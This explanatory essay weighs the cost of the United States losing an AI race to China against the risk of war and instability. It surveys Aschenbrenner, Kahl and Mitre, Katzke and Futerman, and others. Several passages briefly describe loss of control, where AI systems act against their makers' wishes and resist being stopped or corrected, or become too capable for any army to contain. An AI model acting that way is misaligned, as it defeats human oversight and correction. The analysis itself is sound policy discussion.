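# Losing an AI Race to a Revisionist Rival: Does the Cost Outweigh the Danger of Instability?

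## The race, the rival and the two risks

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and since about 2024 American politicians have described the relationship between the two countries as a race. The word implies that the country that reaches the most powerful AI first will gain a large and lasting advantage, and that the other will suffer for coming second. People who believe this tend to conclude that the United States should go as fast as it can and accept the hazards. Others think the hazards are the bigger problem. A frightened rival might attack, two armed forces might blunder into a war that neither government wanted, or companies in a hurry might build systems that nobody can control.

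The two risks are hard to compare, partly because people use "losing" and "instability" to mean several different things, and partly because they disagree about what lies at the end of the race.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A company could give such a system its accounts, a contract dispute and a software fault, and get work about as good as its own staff's. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The best programs already have this kind of advantage in chess, where no grandmaster can hope to win a match against them. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage over physicists, hackers and generals.

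Writers draw the line between AGI and superintelligence in different places, and political debate tends to ignore it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans "across all cognitive domains", which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Most researchers would call that superintelligence. The distinction matters because how much danger a country should accept to win the race depends on what it expects the technology to do. A machine that does a competent accountant's job makes an economy richer, but one that plans better than every rival strategist might, if the strongest claims hold, give its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead that lets its holder defeat or coerce every rival, including nuclear-armed ones, with acceptable losses.

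A lead is how far one country's best AI is ahead of another's, usually given in months. Racing means developing AI with the overriding aim of doing so before a rival. Pacing, its opposite, means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI, alone or by agreement.

### Where the word "revisionist" comes from

A revisionist power is a state that wants to change the international order (its borders, its rules or its ranking of states). The standard example is Germany in the 1930s, and the word dates from the same period. After the First World War, Germany and Hungary wanted to revise the peace treaties that had taken territory from them, while France and its allies wanted to keep the treaties unchanged.

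International relations theorists later broadened the term. Hans Morgenthau, in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), distinguished states that defend the existing distribution of power from those that try to overturn it. A. F. K. Organski, in *World Politics* (1958), divided states into satisfied and dissatisfied, and argued that the danger of a major war is greatest when a dissatisfied challenger becomes as powerful as the dominant state. By the 1990s many scholars assumed that states mostly want security. Randall Schweller objected in 1994 that some states want more, and that a theory without such states could not explain why any state needs to feel insecure.

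Revisionist aims range from the small, such as wanting more votes at the International Monetary Fund, to the large, such as wanting a neighbour's coast. The first Trump administration called China and Russia revisionist in its National Security Strategy of December 2017. In a fact sheet preserved as the American Institute in Taiwan's *President Donald J. Trump Announces a National Security Strategy* (2017), White House officials accused both countries of using technology, propaganda and coercion "to shape a world antithetical to our interests and values". A newspaper summary in ChinaFile's *Trump National Security Strategy Sees US Confronting China and Russia* defined "revisionist" more mildly, as seeking to change the global status quo. How well either description fits China is disputed.

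### The security dilemma, strategic stability and striking first

Two countries can frighten each other even if neither is revisionist. In what John Herz called the "security dilemma" in 1950, the steps one state takes to be safer make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. If a country builds a missile shield to protect its cities, its rival has to worry that its own missiles would no longer deter an attack, so it builds more. The first country sees the new missiles and feels it was right to want a shield. Computing power can create the same problem. A data centre that trains a model to find and repair holes in a country's networks can also train one to break into another country's, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing.

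Much of the argument about racing depends on whether the rival is caught in this dilemma or is a true revisionist. Restraint may calm a rival that is only frightened, but one that wants to remake the international order may see it as an opportunity.

Strategic stability means that no major power has a strong reason to strike first or to build up arms in haste. During the later Cold War, both superpowers kept nuclear missiles on submarines that the other could not reliably find. Neither could expect to destroy the other's whole arsenal in a surprise attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first, even in a crisis.

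When stability fails, a state may strike first for one of two reasons. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the usual example. Iraq had no bomb and was not about to attack, but Israel's government did not want to wait until Iraq had one. A pre-emptive attack answers a strike that the attacker thinks is imminent. Many people consider Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967 pre-emptive, since Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, although historians still argue about how close an Egyptian attack was. Politicians often blur the two, because pre-emption sounds more like self-defence. The Bush administration spoke of pre-emption before it invaded Iraq in 2003, but most scholars regard that war as preventive. With AI, the main fear is a preventive attack. A government that expects its rival to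 be unbeatable in two years has a reason to act this year, whatever the rival intends.

### Three ways to lose, and five races

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, and Jim Mitre, of the research organisation RAND, summarise their July 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article. They count at least five races between the United States and China. These are races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy and to build the "global tech stack", along with a race to the bottom. A country can lose four of these races, and the losses fall into three kinds.

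Most people take losing the AI race to mean losing the race to innovate, the sprint to build the best models and reach AGI. Kahl and Mitre judged that American companies had a narrow lead, which they credited partly to American controls on the export of advanced chips. They thought the lead was fragile because China was catching up through its own research and through theft. They also doubted that being first would settle much, because if the most advanced models become widely available, the advantage goes to whoever uses them best.

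A country can also fall behind in adoption and exports, even while its laboratories lead. At home, in Kahl and Mitre's account, American firms excel at software but trail in physical industries, while China leads the world in installing industrial robots and runs "dark factories" that work around the clock with no one inside. Abroad, the two countries compete over whose tech stack other countries rely on, meaning the chips, data centres, models and technical standards. American investors seek returns and so favour wealthy partners, while China offers much of Africa, Asia and Latin America subsidised systems that are good enough. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that America would be winning if 80 per cent of the world ran on American technology and losing if 80 per cent ran on Chinese technology.

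Some members of Congress believe that this loss has begun inside the United States. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China found that American businesses already make wide use of Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The buyers want low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best, and the committees found no American open-weight model that competes at the same price. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash runs several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built the flagship model of its coding tool Cursor on one from China's Moonshot AI. The committees' chairmen compare this with the use of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and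 ZTE. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid billions to have it removed. The chairmen want a ban on such Chinese models in federal systems and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

A country with the best laboratories in the world can still fall behind in military use if it fails to get their work into its armed forces. Kahl and Mitre think the United States risks this because its security agencies lack early access to new models, buy slowly and resist changes in how they operate, whereas China's policy of civil-military fusion obliges commercial developers to share with the armed forces. China's handicap is hardware. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which cites a CNBC story, the U.S.-China commission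 found in its latest annual report that China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind American designers.

All of this assumes that the race can be won. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, flatly denies that AI has a clear endpoint, as building a nuclear weapon or landing on the moon did. On that view, a country can fall behind and later catch up, as countries do in steel or shipbuilding. A country can lose permanently only if some capability locks in the advantage of whoever has it first.

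### What "instability" can mean

The race to the bottom is the only one of the five that both countries should want to avoid. Hurrying gives each side a reason to cut corners on safety, and Kahl and Mitre fear three results: misuse of AI by rogue states or terrorists, unintended military escalation, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. They recommend crisis simulations and narrow cooperation with China on safety, modeled on the nuclear guardrails that the United States and the Soviet Union set up during the Cold War.

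People who worry about instability between states usually mean one of three things, and some would do far more harm than others. The worst is a deliberate war between great powers. For instance, one side might decide that it has to destroy the other's data centres before they produce something it cannot counter.

Crises can also escalate by mistake. In September 1983, sunlight reflected off clouds caused a Soviet early-warning satellite to report American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. AI could add to this risk if armed forces let it speed up their decisions, leaving someone like Petrov less time to question an alarm. The risk also depends on who is in charge. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in 2024 that Xi Jinping's concentration of personal authority had "increased the risk of miscalculation and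 conflict".

An arms race may also run for decades without a war. The United States and the Soviet Union together held most of the world's roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and never fought each other directly. Their standoff was expensive and frightening but not catastrophic, and someone who dreads defeat could reasonably prefer it to losing, though it is much harder to prefer a war. An argument that racing "causes instability" therefore proves little until we know whether "instability" means a long standoff or a war.

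A country could lose control of its AI even while far ahead of every rival and at peace with all of them. The risk still belongs in the comparison because haste may make it more likely.

### How the race reached Washington

Congress created the U.S.-China commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The top recommendation in the commission's November 2024 report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. For this program, it recommended multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before others. All 12 members voted to approve the report.

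Companies were pressing the same idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". The administration was receptive. CISAC's *The Real AI Race*, a Stanford page with the opening of the *Foreign Affairs* article, cites an early executive order on America's "global AI dominance" and Sacks's argument in May 2025 that winning the race justified selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

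On 23 July 2025 the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which contains more than 90 federal actions. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarises its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, describe the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and compare that race to the space race. But the plan then turns to who will have the largest AI "ecosystem" and so set the world's standards, which is closer to Sacks's 80 per cent than to a sprint for AGI.

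In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China's getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He went further on 8 September, telling an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* interprets his remarks as aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he also ruled out a pause, saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

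Four days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed. Trump responded on 13 September from his golf resort in Ireland. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports him saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not come about. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that companies were free to slow themselves down, but that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us". TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* presented his remark alongside Trump's. Bessent made a similar argument to a House committee in mid-September, saying that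 it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

None of the three men said which kind of losing he meant, although Bessent's warning about China "pulling away" suggests he was thinking more about who has the best models than about who leads the export market.

Washington has since opened a dialogue with Beijing on what officials on both sides describe as shared risks of "super intelligence", though neither government has promised to slow down. Bessent described the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York in November 2026. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the two sides would compare how they test advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents.

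## The case that losing would be worse

Bessent and Trump said that losing to China would be ruinous, but neither explained how one country's better software would ruin another country. Business leaders have made the claim just as boldly. Transformer quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much fuller explanation in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The argument goes like this:

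1. Whoever leads in advanced AI will have a decisive advantage.
2. The advantage compounds, so a country that loses the lead can't get it back.
3. China is a revisionist power that would use the advantage to coerce others.
4. No agreement would reliably stop China from seeking it.
5. Therefore the United States should race, and accept the risks of racing.

### How a lead could decide everything

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological edge big enough to achieve "complete world domination". An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes two ways to get one. A superintelligence might break into a rival's command systems and disable them, or keep improving itself until nobody else's science could catch up. The writer is sceptical, but found Silicon Valley's views on AI easier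 to understand after learning the term.

Aschenbrenner expects a country with superintelligence to have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the smartest human and working day and night. If they worked on weapons, he thinks they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Between 1900 and 2000, armies went from horses and rifles to stealth aircraft and guided bombs. An army that made no progress during such a decade would have no chance against one that kept up.

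Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and it roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. Attackers normally want three to five times the defender's numbers, but the coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He credits this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided munitions, early stealth, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

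Nobody expects either country to be 20 years ahead in AI, so the comparison with the Gulf War depends on how many years of ordinary progress a year of lead is worth. If AI compressed a century of research into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30, which is the size of the gap in the Gulf War. If AI only doubled the speed of military research, a two-year lead would be worth four years, and we could learn little from Iraq's defeat. The Gulf War shows what a 20-year gap can do, but it is no evidence that AI would create one. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows how much unforeseen frictions would slow progress, though he thinks a decisive advantage doesn't require "godlike" inventions.

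Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. China does, and even a very backward army can deter an attack if it can destroy the attacker's cities. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would let the leader destroy or block those weapons. Better sensors would find the submarines and mobile launchers meant to survive a first strike. Millions of mouse-sized drones could enter the rival's territory and sabotage its forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile left. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough to do this.

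He also thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if there is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. A few months could then separate a system about as clever as a person from a far cleverer one, which might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before any factory had built a drone. This claim is much bolder than the one about two years, and no precedent like the Gulf War supports it.

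### Whether a lost lead is gone for good

ChinaTalk's *AI Race* distinguishes definite races from indefinite ones, which have no clear finish line and allow a loser to reverse the result later. Military competition has usually been indefinite. Germany, for example, lost one world war, recovered, and attempted conquest again two decades later. People who call the AI race existential think it is definite. *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, warns that "Falling behind may mean never catching up", because the technology gets faster with each stage of the race.

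That reasoning is incomplete, because faster progress makes each month of lead a larger gap in capability without making the lead any longer. Suppose that both countries improve along the same curve, with China a year behind. If AI doubles in capability every year, American systems are always twice as capable as Chinese ones. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same lag makes American systems about 4,000 times as capable (2 to the power of 12 is 4,096). But China will still have what America has now in a year.

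The same goes for the economy. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that automated labour could raise growth to tens of per cent a year, and that within a decade the leaders' output would far exceed everyone else's. If one country grew at 30 per cent a year and an equally rich one at 3 per cent, the first would be about ten times as rich after ten years. But a country that is one year behind on AI should get the same growth one year later, unless something stops it. A loss would be permanent only if the leader used its temporary advantage to hold the follower back, for example by disabling its data centres or cutting it off from chips. That depends largely on whether the advantage is decisive and whether the leader is willing to use it.

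Until someone has such an advantage, Aschenbrenner believes, leads are easy to lose. Google looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was competing seriously with it a year and a half later. He thought China could also catch up, by building more and stealing more. It could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He wrote that the key ideas behind a new model might fit into an hour's phone call, and that a spy who stole the finished model would not need them. Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, similarly judges that Chinese laboratories' models are not far behind in intelligence, although democracies have a substantial lead in computing power.

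Some analysts do not assume that the first country to build AGI will stop a second from building it too. In a report on how AGI might shift power between Washington and Beijing, CNAS (2026) analyses the choices policymakers would face in several phases. In the last phase, both countries have AGI.

### China's intentions

Aschenbrenner is surer of China's capabilities than of its intentions. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP [Chinese Communist Party]," he writes, and he allows that it might behave responsibly abroad. He argues from its record, which includes the detention of about a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, the threat to take Taiwan by force and the stated aim of a China-centred world order. Another opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, expresses no such doubt. It states that the party wants to make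 China the world's sole superpower and is "perfectly willing to use coercion" to do so.

Only part of this record concerns foreign policy. The party's treatment of people it already rules, in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, is good evidence of what it would do with better tools of repression, but weaker evidence that it would coerce Japan or the United States. Still, Aschenbrenner thinks it reckless to bet on a dictator's restraint if there is even a possibility that the dictatorship would use an unbeatable advantage to rule the world indefinitely.

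### Why not agree to slow down?

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", even though two governments that fear the race could in principle agree to slow it. He argues that an arms agreement lasts only if cheating brings little advantage. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each. If one side had secretly built another hundred, the other would still have had enough to destroy the cheat. But if both had given up nuclear weapons entirely, a side that secretly built ten would have faced a rival with none. He thinks an agreement on AI would be like the second case, because a few months of secret work might give the cheat a decisive lead. Each side would know this and expect the other to cheat.

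Verification is also a problem. Inspectors can count missiles and compare the total with a limit, but the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a conservative American research group, thinks applying this method to AI is a mistake. It regards AI as a general-purpose capability, in which countries compete over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. It also believes that China, which is behind, would gain by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. It compares the danger with Germany's secret rearmament in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, and with Soviet arms control.

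Some people who want an American lead don't think China would cheat. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, argues that both countries have good reason to want strict safeguards, and that China would be much more likely to agree to them if the United States were comfortably ahead. Noahpinion and the National Institute for Public Policy both start from the fact that China is behind, but they disagree about whether a government in that position would keep its word. Even Dario Amodei, after urging the industry to slow down, said the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China might refuse, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

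Aschenbrenner wants a deal with China, but only once the United States is clearly going to win. He expects China to accept at that point because it would have no better option. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

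### Spending the lead on safety

The most unusual part of Aschenbrenner's argument is that a big lead makes AI itself safer. He takes loss of control seriously and thinks developers may have to stop at critical moments, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can trust their systems. They might also have to move much of their computing power from making AI more capable to making it do what they intend. A country can do this without falling behind only if it is well ahead. After a six-month pause, a country with a two-year lead would still be eighteen months ahead, while one with a two-month lead would be four months behind.

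Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. If the race is close, he expects both countries to rush to build machines vastly smarter than humans without pausing for safety, and he thinks even a narrow American win would probably be "pyrrhic". In his view, racing therefore supports safety, as long as it starts early enough to build a lead.

Aschenbrenner wants America to have a lead so that it can slow down when it needs to. The plan works only if America is willing to give up some of that lead, and his own argument gives it a reason not to. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, a nervous president would be reluctant to give up six of them. Some officials already sound unwilling. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems and said that "the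 risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well what AI systems do matches what people want).

### American advantage as the basis of stability

Hal Brands, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, denies that US advantage and stability conflict. In *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), a collection he edited, he argues that Cold War ideas of stability "conceal strategic traps" and that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". Both quotations come from a review by Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University.

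If a small lead in AI could turn into a decisive one, it would be frightening for the two countries to be roughly level, because each might win or lose everything within months. Someone might favor parity because of the Cold War, but stability then depended on neither superpower being able to win by striking first. A wide gap in AI could be calmer, since the weaker side would know it couldn't win. Organski's theory of dissatisfied challengers also supports this view.

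Brands's thesis also requires that the advantage last. Mark Leonard, who wrote the book's penultimate chapter, predicts that AI "will get commodified, erasing any first-mover advantage", meaning that it will become a cheap product that anyone can buy. Alnajar notes that Brands writes that first movers are "eventually overtaken" but applies this to the leads of America's rivals and not to America's own. If Leonard is right, a policy that relies on an American lead to keep the peace will stop working when that lead disappears, and Washington would need another plan.

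### What losing could cost

People who fear a Chinese victory mention at least six kinds of damage. The most direct is military coercion, because a government that can no longer protect its nuclear forces may have to give way when threatened. Hacking could have a similar effect at less risk to the attacker, since a country that can switch off its rival's power grid and military networks may not need to fire any weapons. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI models are already the decisive tools of attack and defence in cyberspace. He concluded that the security of America and its allies depends on having as big a lead over China as possible (quoted in NonZero Newsletter).

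The second kind is authoritarian rule that never ends. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In December 1989, Romania's army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu, who was dead within days. Aschenbrenner fears that robotic soldiers and police would never refuse, and that AI could use almost perfect lie detection to monitor every citizen for disloyalty. Anthropic's paper singles out the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use advanced AI in this way.

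But China would not have to win the race to do this at home. A party whose AI was a year behind America's could still build an obedient police force, only a year later. The deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer after an American victory even includes a promise not to interfere. An American lead would therefore protect other countries from permanent Communist rule more than it would protect the Chinese.

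Third, losing would weaken American alliances. Countries align with Washington partly for its protection and technology, and both would look less attractive if China had the better AI. Real Clear Defense's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025), which CNAS summarises on its website, warns that countries have begun to rely less on the American tech industry and that China's cheap exports leave it well placed to benefit. An ally that ran its ports and hospitals on Chinese systems might hesitate to join American sanctions.

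Such a country would also depend economically on China, because Chinese suppliers could raise prices or cut it off. American politicians worry that the United States could end up in this position. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that if the country fell behind on AI, it would "fall behind everywhere".

Control of standards and infrastructure is a less visible kind of power. Brands wrote in his Bloomberg column *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (2025) that the country that leads in an era's key technologies tends to set that era's rules. Companies everywhere have to make their products work with the systems most people use, and the owner of those systems can decide what they show and hide. Vice President JD Vance may have had this in mind when he worried about Americans being "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

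The last is the spread of surveillance. A government that buys a Chinese "smart city" system gets cameras and software that can both manage traffic and track dissidents. It then has much of the equipment for a police state, even if it didn't set out to build one.

### Losing to cheap, good-enough AI

Of these six, only military coercion on the largest scale and imposing authoritarian rule on other countries require a decisive advantage. China could bring about the other four by selling useful products at low prices.

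In the Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, argue that China is competing to get everyone to use Chinese AI rather than to build the best AI. To that end, it subsidises its companies, protects their home market, encourages them to merge and helps them expand abroad. Picarsic and de La Bruyère think China is already winning in AI-driven social media and shopping, through ByteDance, Shein and Temu, and that America has nothing to match DJI's drones or Kuka's industrial robots. They expect the use of one Chinese product to encourage the use of others, since a farmer who already uses a Chinese platform will find it easiest to add a Chinese drone. They also expect Beijing to gain influence over how social media feeds rank information and how surveillance systems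 decide who is a risk.

The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), which FDD republished in part, puts American companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at roughly $700 billion. It warns that China steals intellectual property, subsidises its own producers, blocks foreign competitors and then floods world markets. In *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots*, McGee writes that American companies are betting on superintelligence while Chinese ones use "good enough" AI to guide robotic arms, screen hospital patients and catch defects on production lines. He considers an American defeat by this route far likelier than human extinction from AI. McDonald and Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, also believe that using AI at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model.

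None of these writers' arguments depends on an intelligence explosion or a way to find submarines, and some of the writers recommend nearly the opposite of what Aschenbrenner does. He wants American laboratories to guard their secrets and work with the armed forces, while McGuire wants tighter controls on chip exports. Picarsic and de La Bruyère think guarding technology doesn't work. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that they say undercut OpenAI through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. They would close the American market to Chinese AI and encourage American companies to open-source their own so that the rest of the world adopts it. But a company that open-sources its best model also gives China the technology Aschenbrenner wants to keep secret.

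Sacks and Aschenbrenner also disagree about where computing power should go. Sacks thinks selling chips to the Gulf states helps America win, while Aschenbrenner wants the big data centres in the United States rather than in "dictatorships that offer easy money".

The adoption argument also justifies much less risk. Losing export markets to China would be expensive, and removing Chinese models from American companies might cost billions, as removing Huawei's equipment did. But a country can recover from those losses, and it would be absurd to accept a higher chance of nuclear war to avoid them. Rushing to build superintelligence wouldn't help much either, because a factory owner choosing between an American robot and a Chinese one mostly cares whether it works and what it costs.

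### Which premises matter most

The case for accepting grave risks therefore depends mainly on whether a lead would be decisive and lasting. China's intentions matter too, but advocates don't have to be certain about them, because even a modest chance that China would abuse an unbeatable, permanent advantage would be alarming.

The argument also depends on distrust of agreements, because two countries that could reliably slow down together would not need to race. But much of that distrust comes from the belief that a lead would be decisive. A government has little reason to cheat for a lead of a few months if that lead would decide nothing. The argument also assumes that racing would keep America ahead, but racing might only make both countries go faster.

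The belief that a lead would be decisive also makes racing more dangerous, because it gives the country that is behind a motive for a preventive attack. Aschenbrenner accepts this and expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", at least initially. He also sees "a real chance" that the race will end during a world war.

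## The case that racing is the greater danger

Aschenbrenner supports racing even though he thinks the race could end during a world war. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford accept his central premises but conclude that the United States should not race. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, as advocates of racing claim, and work out what else would follow.

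### The racers' premise turned against them

On this view, a country has reason to race for superintelligence only if the first to build it gains a decisive military advantage. That requires superintelligence to cause a sudden jump in military power, since rivals could match or interfere with a gradual improvement. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence.

Suppose China's leaders learn that an American project is two years from a system that could do all this. Once the system works, China's survival will depend on American goodwill. Until then, China can hack the laboratories, bomb the data centres or destroy the factories that make the chips. The more decisive China's leaders expect the system to be, the stronger their reason to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) gives a shorter version of the argument,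 in which China has to choose between "permanent subordination to US power" and military action.

Katzke and Futerman do not expect China to choose an all-out nuclear war, because American retaliation would be about as bad as defeat. They think China might risk a smaller attack, using hacking, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope that Washington would not escalate. They call such an attack pre-emptive, though the usual term is preventive.

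If a system can defeat China's armed forces, as the case for racing assumes, it can probably defeat America's too, so no army could regain control of it if American engineers lost it. If the armed forces could contain the system, it would not be decisive, and there would be little reason to race for it. Katzke and Futerman also fear that whoever controlled the system could use it to overthrow American democracy.

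The trap that Katzke and Futerman describe applies to fewer people than its name suggests. Sacks wants the world to run on American technology, and a country can pursue that without hoping to disarm China. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States could keep a general technological lead without racing for superintelligence, and when they wrote, they thought this was the dominant view in American politics. They are arguing against Aschenbrenner and the Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China commission recommended.

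### What the trap assumes about China

The argument only works if China understands the stakes, can see what the United States is doing and acts rationally to protect itself.

Chinese leaders may not understand the stakes. Katzke and Futerman argue that in that case China isn't racing, so the United States has no reason to race either. But an American strategist might see China's lack of awareness as a reason to race, so as to be far ahead by the time China understood. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, offer some support for this strategy. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it, which makes an early attack less likely. But the strategy depends on China remaining unaware, and American officials could alert it by repeatedly saying in public that whoever wins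 AI wins everything.

Secrecy looks even less promising. An American project would need enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many well-known researchers, and China could watch all of them. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman admit that a project would be easier to hide if developers learned to train a model across many scattered sites. But they think that for now the United States faces a dilemma, because China can steal the research and keep up if its spies get in, and has only force left if they can't. Tight security may even make an attack easier, because it concentrates the project in a few guarded places.

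A rational China would want to stop an American superintelligence, but it would also consider whether an attack would succeed and how the United States would respond. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would work, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers. Katzke and Futerman have therefore shown that China would have a motive to attack, but not that it would.

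### Dangers that don't need a decisive machine

Rendall and colleagues make a broader case, which holds even if superintelligence wouldn't be decisive, as long as governments fear that it might be. They see three risks in a race: that China overtakes the United States, that the two countries go to war, and that people lose control of AI altogether.

Rendall and colleagues point out that only one country can finish first, and it may not be the United States. Alone, this is a weak objection to racing, because a country that stops racing is even more likely to lose. It has force only if American racing makes China race harder, which they think could happen. They see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race will persuade it to try, which would bring about the defeat that supporters of racing most want to avoid.

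Their second risk, war, comes partly from ignorance. Governments can't measure the quality of a rival's AI models the way they can count its missile silos by satellite, and the tests that developers use are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win. One of them might go into a crisis unaware that the other had already hacked its networks. A race would also push armed forces to automate more of their decisions, which leaves less time to discover such mistakes.

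Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, agrees that uncertainty is the danger but thinks reaching AGI quickly might be safer than reaching it slowly. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, she argues that the riskiest time is before AGI arrives, when each side has to guess what the other can do. Once it arrives, AGI might help governments foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

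Kreps's reply counters the view that slower is always safer, but it gives Aschenbrenner little support. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, the size of data centres and other visible signs, whereas he wants laboratories to keep their secrets. She also concedes that a country that opens up may lose out to one that doesn't.

### Loss of control as a cost of racing

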